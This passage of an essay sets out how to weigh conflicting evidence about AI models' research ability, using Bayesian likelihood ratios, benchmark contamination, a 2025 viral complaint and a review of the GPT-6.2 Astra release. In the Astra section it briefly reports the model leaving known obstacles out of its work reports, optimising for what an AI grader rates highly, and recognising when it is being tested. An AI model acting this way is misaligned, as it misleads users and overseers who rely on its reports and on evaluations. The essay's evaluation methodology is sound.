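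Both statements could be true. If discoveries are getting harder to make, AI might do a great deal of useful work and still only keep progress at its old pace. Kavukcuoglu might also have had in mind gains that came after the October figures. The October report deserves more weight on the pace of progress, because Google DeepMind described what it had measured. The interview is evidence that Kavukcuoglu believes AI matters to the company's research, but it includes no estimate of how large the effect is. Google DeepMind also has mixed motives, since a low figure may reassure regulators and a high one may impress customers.

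### Whose forecasts have held up

An experiment to settle whether Anthropic's staff are 12 times as productive would take too long to wait for. Forecasts of benchmark scores and revenue can be checked against results, so they offer a way to test the judgement of the people making claims. In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The public and superforecasters, who are generalists with strong past records, did badly. AI experts did better but still underestimated progress. The leaders of AI companies came closest, though they were slightly too optimistic.

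So company leaders' forecasts had some value despite their commercial motive. They had seen unreleased models and knew their own plans, which probably helped. But anyone who always predicts rapid progress would also look accurate after 18 months of it, so a single period can't distinguish good judgement from habitual optimism. Todd, who had been more bullish than most, still greatly underestimated progress on the FrontierMath benchmark, predicting a score of 32% by the end of 2026 when models reached 94% by September.

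Outside experts also expected less acceleration than METR found. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, a prominent forecaster of AI progress, had expected a speedup of only 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026, and that METR's own team had not expected a substantial one. METR's conclusion is somewhat more credible because it went against the team's expectations. People at Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing rapid acceleration for months, and they now look more accurate than their critics on this question. But METR's data came from Anthropic, so the assessment is only a partly independent test of the claims of Anthropic's staff.

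Revenue is harder to inflate than a poll, but it can also give a false impression of acceleration. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) reports that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold. Total growth sped up largely because Anthropic had become a larger part of the total, which can happen even if neither company grows faster than before.

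### Questions for an insider

Suppose the head of the small lab hears from a friend at an AI company that the company's next model "chooses experiments better than our senior people". The friend may well be right, and the lab head could find out how much she knows by asking a few questions.

The first thing to establish about an employee's claim is how much access she had to the model. She may have used it on her own project for a month, or she may only have heard about it at lunch. The amount of computing the model had also matters, because a lab may be unable to afford the same performance even after the model is released.

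What she is free to say also matters. If her contract lets her praise the model but not describe its failures, the lab head should expect to hear praise whether the model is good or not. For a published assessment, the equivalent question is who could remove evidence or stop publication. Anthropic could veto METR's entire review of the February report, though it removed nothing. Anthropic did remove evidence from the November assessment, but METR could disclose this and say whether its findings depended on that evidence, so readers at least knew that something important was missing.

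An AI company employee's motives are worth knowing, but there is no standard way to adjust for them. Owning shares in the company gives her a reason to exaggerate the model's ability, while wanting to avoid regulation might give her a reason to understate it. It helps more to ask her about something awkward for her or her employer, such as the worst experiment the model chose last week. If she describes a run that wasted four days of computing and explains how she found out, she has probably watched the model closely.

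Finally, the lab head can ask her what she said about the previous model before its release, and whether it proved true. If she doesn't remember, the lab head can write down the date, her exact claim about the new model and the result that would show it was wrong. Once the company releases the model, the lab can test the claim on its own experiments and use the result to judge how much to trust her about the next one.

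## Combining signals that disagree

Evidence about a model's research ability can conflict even after an evaluator has checked every piece of it. For example, a friend at the AI company may praise the model and a benchmark may rank it near the top, while two colleagues have given up on it. Averaging these signals would be a mistake, because some of them would have looked much the same whether or not the model was good at research.

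### Prior odds and likelihood ratios

Bayes' rule weighs evidence by how well it separates a true claim from a false one:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

The prior odds describe how likely the claim seemed before the evidence arrived. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Suppose the head of the small lab has tried ten highly recommended models and found two worth adopting. The odds that the next one is worth adopting then start at 2 to 8, or 1 to 4. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4 makes the odds even, and evidence with a ratio of 1 doesn't change them.

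Nobody knows exactly how probable the evidence would be if the claim were true or if it were false, but it is usually enough to know whether the ratio of those two probabilities is closer to 1, 10 or 100. Most of the benefit comes from asking how often the same evidence would turn up if the claim were false.

### A viral report and a panel

Suppose a useless model would impress one user in 1,000, perhaps because that user had an easy problem. If 10,000 people try it, the chance that at least one of them is impressed is

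1 − 0.999^10,000 ≈ 99.995%.

A useful model would also impress at least one of them, so the existence of a glowing report has a likelihood ratio very close to 1 and leaves the odds at 1 to 4.

A glowing report is much stronger evidence if it comes from a user the lab head chose beforehand than if it went viral. The lab head would not have seen the viral report if it hadn't been glowing. Suppose a useful model would impress one user in ten, and a model that isn't useful would impress one in a thousand. If the lab head picks a user at random and that user is impressed, the likelihood ratio is 0.1 / 0.001, or 100.

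Hostile reviews have the same problem. An excellent model that infuriates only one user in 1,000 will still infuriate about ten in 10,000, and the angriest review may spread the most. Counting reports would help if we knew how many people had tried the model and posted nothing, but social media rarely shows that.

Now suppose the lab head chooses ten researchers in advance, and eight of them find the model useful. If a useful model pleases 80% of researchers and a useless one pleases 30%, the ratio is

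(0.8 / 0.3)⁸ × (0.2 / 0.7)² ≈ 209.

That moves the odds from 1 to 4 to about 52 to 1, or a 98% chance that the model is useful. The result depends heavily on the assumptions, though:

| What is true of the panel | Likelihood ratio |
| --- | --- |
| Ten independent opinions, eight positive | 209 |
| Five pairs who worked together and agreed, four pairs positive | 14 |
| Everyone followed the first person to speak | 2.7 |
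| Ten independent opinions, eight positive, but a useless model would please 60% | 2.5 |

The last row is a serious possibility. Most developers in METR's 2025 trial believed that AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down, so a panel asked about speed might well approve of a useless tool. The lab head can estimate how readily the panel approves of a tool by giving some members an older, weaker model without telling them which model they have.

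### A score that may be contaminated

The earlier correction for memorised answers doesn't help an evaluator who only suspects that a test has leaked. Suppose a model with the ability gets a high score 90% of the time. A model without it gets a high score 5% of the time if the test hasn't leaked, and 90% if it has. A leak is equally likely for either model.

| Chance that the test leaked | Likelihood ratio of a high score |
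| --- | --- |
| 0% | 18 |
| 10% | 6.7 |
| 30% | 3.0 |
| 50% | 1.9 |

If seeing the answers is enough to get a high score, the likelihood ratio for a high score can't exceed one divided by the chance of a leak. A 10% chance of a leak therefore limits it to 10, even for a perfect score on a very hard test. A possible leak weakens the evidence from a low score less. A low score divides the odds by 9.5 when there is no chance of a leak, and by about 7 when the chance is 30%.

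A second benchmark adds less evidence if it could have leaked along with the first. With a 10% chance of a leak, two high scores would have a combined ratio of 44 if the leaks were independent. If both tests came from the same papers and would have leaked together, the ratio would be only 9.7. Before combining any two signals, the lab head should check whether a single mistake could explain both.

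### Four reasons for disagreement

Multiplying ratios only makes sense when the evidence concerns the same claim about the same model, so it helps to find out why a good score and a bad review differ before combining them. There are four main reasons, and a different observation can identify each one.

**Different model or settings.** This cause is the easiest to check, since it may take only a message asking which version, effort setting and tools the user had. If the user's failed request succeeds on the current version with the benchmark's settings, the difference in model or settings was the cause. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that OpenAI changed its new models substantially in the last three or four days before launch. OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux believed some early reviewers had missed those changes.

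Settings can also distort a comparison between companies. OpenAI's launch chart showed GPT-6.2 Astra scoring 5.5 points higher than Anthropic's Fable 5.2, at 5% of the cost, on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multistep professional work. Mowshowitz points out that the chart shows Fable at its maximum setting, which makes it look extremely expensive. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) adds that Fable's results exclude nine tasks that used a fallback model.

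To check user reports for bias, the evaluator can hide the models' names and ask people chosen in advance to compare the models' work. If the praise or complaints disappear, the original reports were biased. A model's personality can cause this bias. *A Bear Case*, a sceptical forecast from 2025, argues that a friendlier manner easily makes a model feel smarter, and gives an update to GPT-4o as an example. Similarly, an unpleasant model may seem less capable than it is.

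User reports and benchmark scores may disagree because the test is faulty. If a model's score drops sharply on newly written questions of the same kind and difficulty, the model had probably seen the old ones. If people who mark the answers without knowing their source disagree with an automatic grader, the grader is at fault. The second check matters for GPT-6.2 Astra because Mowshowitz finds it very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted.

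If a good score and a bad experience both recur under the same conditions, and the marking is sound, they probably measure different abilities. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives an example from a single tester. GPT-6.2 Astra came first on Terminal-Bench-Science, which tests agents on scientific work, but did no better than GPT-6 Astra on the firm's index of coding agents. So a scientist who reports that the upgrade helps and a programmer who reports that it doesn't could both be right.

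### A complaint from March 2025

All four reasons come up in the argument over Dean Valentine's post *Recent AI model progress feels mostly like bullshit*. The post first appeared on a company blog and then went viral on the forum LessWrong (Romero, 2025, *Even Optimists Say Recent AI Progress Feels Mostly Like Bullshit*).

Valentine and three friends started a company in 2024 that used AI to search large codebases for security flaws. When they switched from GPT-4o to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, their internal benchmark quickly began to saturate. They then tried nearly every major release that promised an improvement. Two later versions of Claude helped a little and the rest made no significant difference, although public benchmark scores kept rising. Most of the other start-up founders Valentine asked described the same experience in other industries.

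The post considers three explanations: AI companies were cheating on benchmarks, benchmarks didn't track usefulness, or the models were clever enough but didn't do what people wanted. Valentine's product was supposed to report only flaws that mattered in live, preferably internet-facing software. Even when the models were given a full description of that requirement, they kept reporting "potential" problems that nobody could exploit. Valentine suspected that training had taught them to sound smart in conversation.

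Commenters offered some evidence against cheating. The search company Kagi ranked models on a private set of questions, and its ranking resembled the public ones. That alone wouldn't rule out leaks that had inflated every model's public score, but Claude's score on Kagi's questions also rose, from 44% for version 3.5 to 53% for version 3.7, which suggests real progress on short puzzles. A commenter from Google DeepMind described several of the company's defences against leaks, but thought that companies were overfitting to well-known benchmarks and that most scores no longer predicted usefulness well.

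Another commenter, who worked on the same security problem, agreed that most new releases had not helped, but considered two Claude versions big releases when Valentine had found them only slightly better. The commenter was also unsure whether OpenAI's reasoning models lacked the ability or just needed different prompts. So even two specialists with their own tests could not rule out a difference in settings.

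Valentine's report has held up fairly well as a description of one product in early 2025, and it fits METR's trial of tools from that period, which found a slowdown. Its broader conclusion, that the reported gains did not reflect usefulness or generality, has held up poorly. Valentine planned to judge future progress mainly by long-running tasks that an employee might do. Agents have since become much better at such tasks, as METR's time horizons and OpenAI's records of its own agents show. In cybersecurity, Valentine's own field, OpenAI now rates its newest models "Critical", which is above "High", according to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

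The post also included a bet that the first model to saturate Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard set of academic questions, would still be unemployable as a software engineer. The exam isn't saturated yet, though Anthropic's launch post for Fable 5.2 reports a score of 74%, up from a best score of 8% in early 2025. The bet looks likely to lose. In September, after using more than 20 billion tokens of GPT-6 Astra, the newsletter Latent Space described it as one of a new class of "fully capable AI Engineers". That is also a user report, however, and the meaning of "unemployable" is open to dispute, since no model has met Epoch AI's standard for its own staff.

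### When to trust users over benchmarks

Valentine was right that existing tests missed something important. Public security benchmarks used isolated blocks of code or small applications, so they did not test whether a model could find its way around a large codebase, work out what the software was supposed to protect, and see where that protection failed. Valentine's team had to do this every day, so it could notice failures that no public benchmark measured.

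Users were complaining about the gap between benchmark scores and real work before METR measured it on real open-source tasks later in 2025. Developers can also turn complaints directly into tests. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety document for that model, has a section on hallucinations in cases users had flagged.

Users are better at noticing that something went wrong than at knowing how often it happens to others, or why. A complaint deserves more weight when it describes a specific failure, when people who haven't read each other's reviews describe the same one, and when no existing benchmark would have caught it. "It stopped halfway through the migration and said it had finished" is useful even from an angry user, because someone else can try to reproduce the failure, which they can't do with "It feels dumb."

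### GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Astra as a model for "your hardest projects" and the cheaper Sol as one for everyday work. Noam Brown of OpenAI wrote that Astra surpassed top human intelligence in some domains. The Chinese outlet 新智元 reported that Theo Browne, an early tester, called Astra OpenAI's worst model release ever, and that another, Matt Shumer, found it basically unusable (*OpenAI翻车！GPT-6.2 Astra被批“史上最差”，内部员工连夜弃用*, 2026).

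Some of this evidence has a likelihood ratio close to 1. OpenAI would praise the model whether it was superb or merely decent. 新智元 also reports that OpenAI's engineers had dropped Astra for a fast version of Sol, but they might well prefer Sol for daily work even if Astra were excellent. OpenAI says that many employees use Sol by default, and on one coding benchmark Sol came within half a point of Astra at a fifth of the cost.

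Admissions against interest are stronger evidence. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said at the launch that the company had more work to do to make the models nice to work with. He would have been unlikely to say this if users loved working with the model. Browne, though hostile, credited Astra with finding problems that other models missed and with occasional brilliant solutions, praise that would have been unlikely if the model were simply bad.

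The disagreement becomes much smaller when the claims are separated.

Good evidence shows that Astra is very good at hard problems with checkable answers. Artificial Analysis ranks it second on its overall index, behind Fable 5.2, and Mowshowitz notes that the two tie at 62 when Fable runs one setting below its maximum. Astra was also first in science workflows and second on a hard physics test. Khanna, Putterman and Song credited it with the main ideas of their spanning-tree algorithm, and their report couldn't have gone wrong in the same way as a benchmark. The model's 100% on ARC-AGI-3 adds little, since GPT-6 Astra had already scored 99.9%.

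OpenAI calls Astra the best model in the world for scientists, partly because it set new highs on Terminal-Bench-Science and the Vals Science Index. In the Vals index, models interpret real biological data and run experiments on a simulated system. OpenAI's claim is plausible for work like that but too broad. Fable 5.2 did better in physics and factual knowledge, and Astra guessed on 59% of the factual questions it couldn't answer correctly. A scientist who needs a melting point she can't easily check may be better off with a model that guesses less often.

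Most of the evidence suggests that Astra is unreliable on long projects. Keverenge reports that early testers complained that it got stuck in unproductive loops, abandoned assignments and wrote confusing summaries. Browne had it work on a project to rewrite the programming language TypeScript in Rust, and it made no progress in seven days. Last-minute changes to the model may explain some of these problems, but ten days after the launch Mowshowitz still found that most feedback was negative.

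The reviews are not a random sample, and 爱范儿, another Chinese outlet, tried the model and thought the criticism somewhat unfair (*GPT-6.2 Astra刚发布即遭大量差评，实测后我觉得它有点冤*, 2026). But two things make the complaints more credible. At least some early testers received GPT-6 Astra more warmly two months earlier, so a general habit of complaining about OpenAI is unlikely to be the whole explanation. OpenAI also found in its own tests that the new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work, which would cause this kind of frustration.

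Astra beat its predecessor by five points on Artificial Analysis' index and by nine percentage points on Terminal-Bench-Science, at a lower price, so the claim that it is OpenAI's worst model is false with respect to ability. It might still be the worst for Browne to work with.

Astra is probably good at choosing the next experiment when it has a fixed problem and can see each result. It has taken the lead on TasteVal from Opus 5.5, but Mowshowitz mentions a possible leak and serious problems that the writer Gwern sees in the benchmark. TasteVal also doesn't test how well a model chooses problems, which Sherburn counts as part of research taste. The size of Astra's advantage over people or other models is too uncertain to justify paying extra for it.

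There is no good evidence that Astra can tell which research ideas are worth pursuing. It scored below chance on TASTE, and its lead on TasteVal doesn't offset that result because the two benchmarks test different abilities.

The claim that Astra can substantially speed up AI research is plausible but unconfirmed. OpenAI rated it "High" for AI self-improvement, the first model it has released to the public with that rating. The rating is more than advertising because it obliges OpenAI to take more precautions. But it is based on the company's own tests and doesn't measure how much faster anyone's research went. No outside study has measured that yet for this model.

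Given these verdicts, the small lab can give Astra well-specified problems and have it look for flaws in other people's work. The lab should check Astra's summaries against the logs and should not use Astra to rank proposals. It is still unclear whether Astra should pick the weekend's experiments, but the lab can use its own data to find out.

### A small blinded test

OpenAI has used a small test of this kind in biology. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes Bio-Probe, which uses 21 experimental results that seven academics had obtained in 2025 or 2026 and not shared publicly. The model reads the background and a hypothesis, then estimates the probability that the experiment supported the hypothesis, which gives more information per item than a yes or no answer.

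The test had 21 items. If half of the hypotheses had held up, the accuracy of a model that guessed would have a standard error of about 11 percentage points. The test could therefore distinguish guessing from 80% accuracy, but not 60% accuracy from 70%.

A lab can build its own version in a few days:

1. List twenty unpublished problems that the lab has already solved, and fix the list before any model sees them. Include experiments that failed, in roughly the proportion that the lab's experiments usually fail.
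2. Write each problem as it looked at the time, without the result or any later hints. Phrase it like an ordinary request. OpenAI found more signs that GPT-6.2 Astra recognises when it is being tested than it had in GPT-6 Astra, and a model may behave differently if it does.
3. Give the same material and a fixed budget to the new model and to a researcher who didn't work on the problem. Add the lab's current model if there is time.
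4. Have someone put all the answers into the same format, remove the names and shuffle them. A tidy list of risks can otherwise give a model away.
5. Ask a researcher who knows the results to pick the better answer to each problem. If the answers are simple predictions, compare them with the results directly.
6. Decide beforehand what score would change the lab's decision, and record how long the marking takes.

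Suppose the lab wants to know whether the new model is clearly better than its junior researchers and would win 70% of these comparisons, or is only equally good and would win half. Fifteen wins out of 20 have a likelihood ratio of about 12 in favour of "clearly better". If the lab started with odds of 1 to 4 on "clearly better", the odds are now 3 to 1. Twelve wins have a ratio of about 1, so the lab would learn almost nothing about which is true. Ten wins count against "clearly better" by nearly 6 to 1. A lab that would be happy with a model as good as its junior researchers should instead compare "equally good" with "worse".

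### Matching claims to evidence

For each common claim, the table gives the signal that deserves the most weight, a signal that can override it, and the easiest test to run next.

| Claim | Most weight | Veto | Cheapest next test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "It makes me twice as fast" | Logged times on tasks that chance assigned to AI or no AI | Checking and cleanup use up the time saved | Toss a coin for each of the next twenty similar tasks and log all the time |
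| "It made a discovery" | The result itself, checked by a computer or specialist | An error, or an earlier paper with the same result | Ask a specialist which paper it most resembles |
| "It had a brilliant idea" | What happened when someone tried it | A fair pilot that fails | Pilot it beside two random ideas from the same list, with a blind scorer |
| "It chooses experiments well" | Results per hour of computing on unseen tasks | It does no better than junior staff on the lab's own experiments | The blinded test above |
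| "It knows which projects matter" | Its choices among new proposals, compared with later results | Its choices change when the proposals swap places | Have it rank ten old, unpublished proposals twice, in different orders |
| "It can do this job alone" | Finished work that meets the standard for an employee | Serious mistakes that it doesn't report | Give it five jobs that staff have already finished |
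| "It's better than the last model" | An independent comparison under equal conditions | The gain disappears on new questions | Run both on last week's requests and hide their names |
| "The new model is terrible" | A specific failure that other people can reproduce | The failure disappears on the current version | Rerun the failed request three times at the recommended settings |
| "It has doubled our company's pace" | An outside assessment with access to internal records | Progress on a fixed measure has not sped up | Ask what doubled, compared with when, and who could remove evidence |
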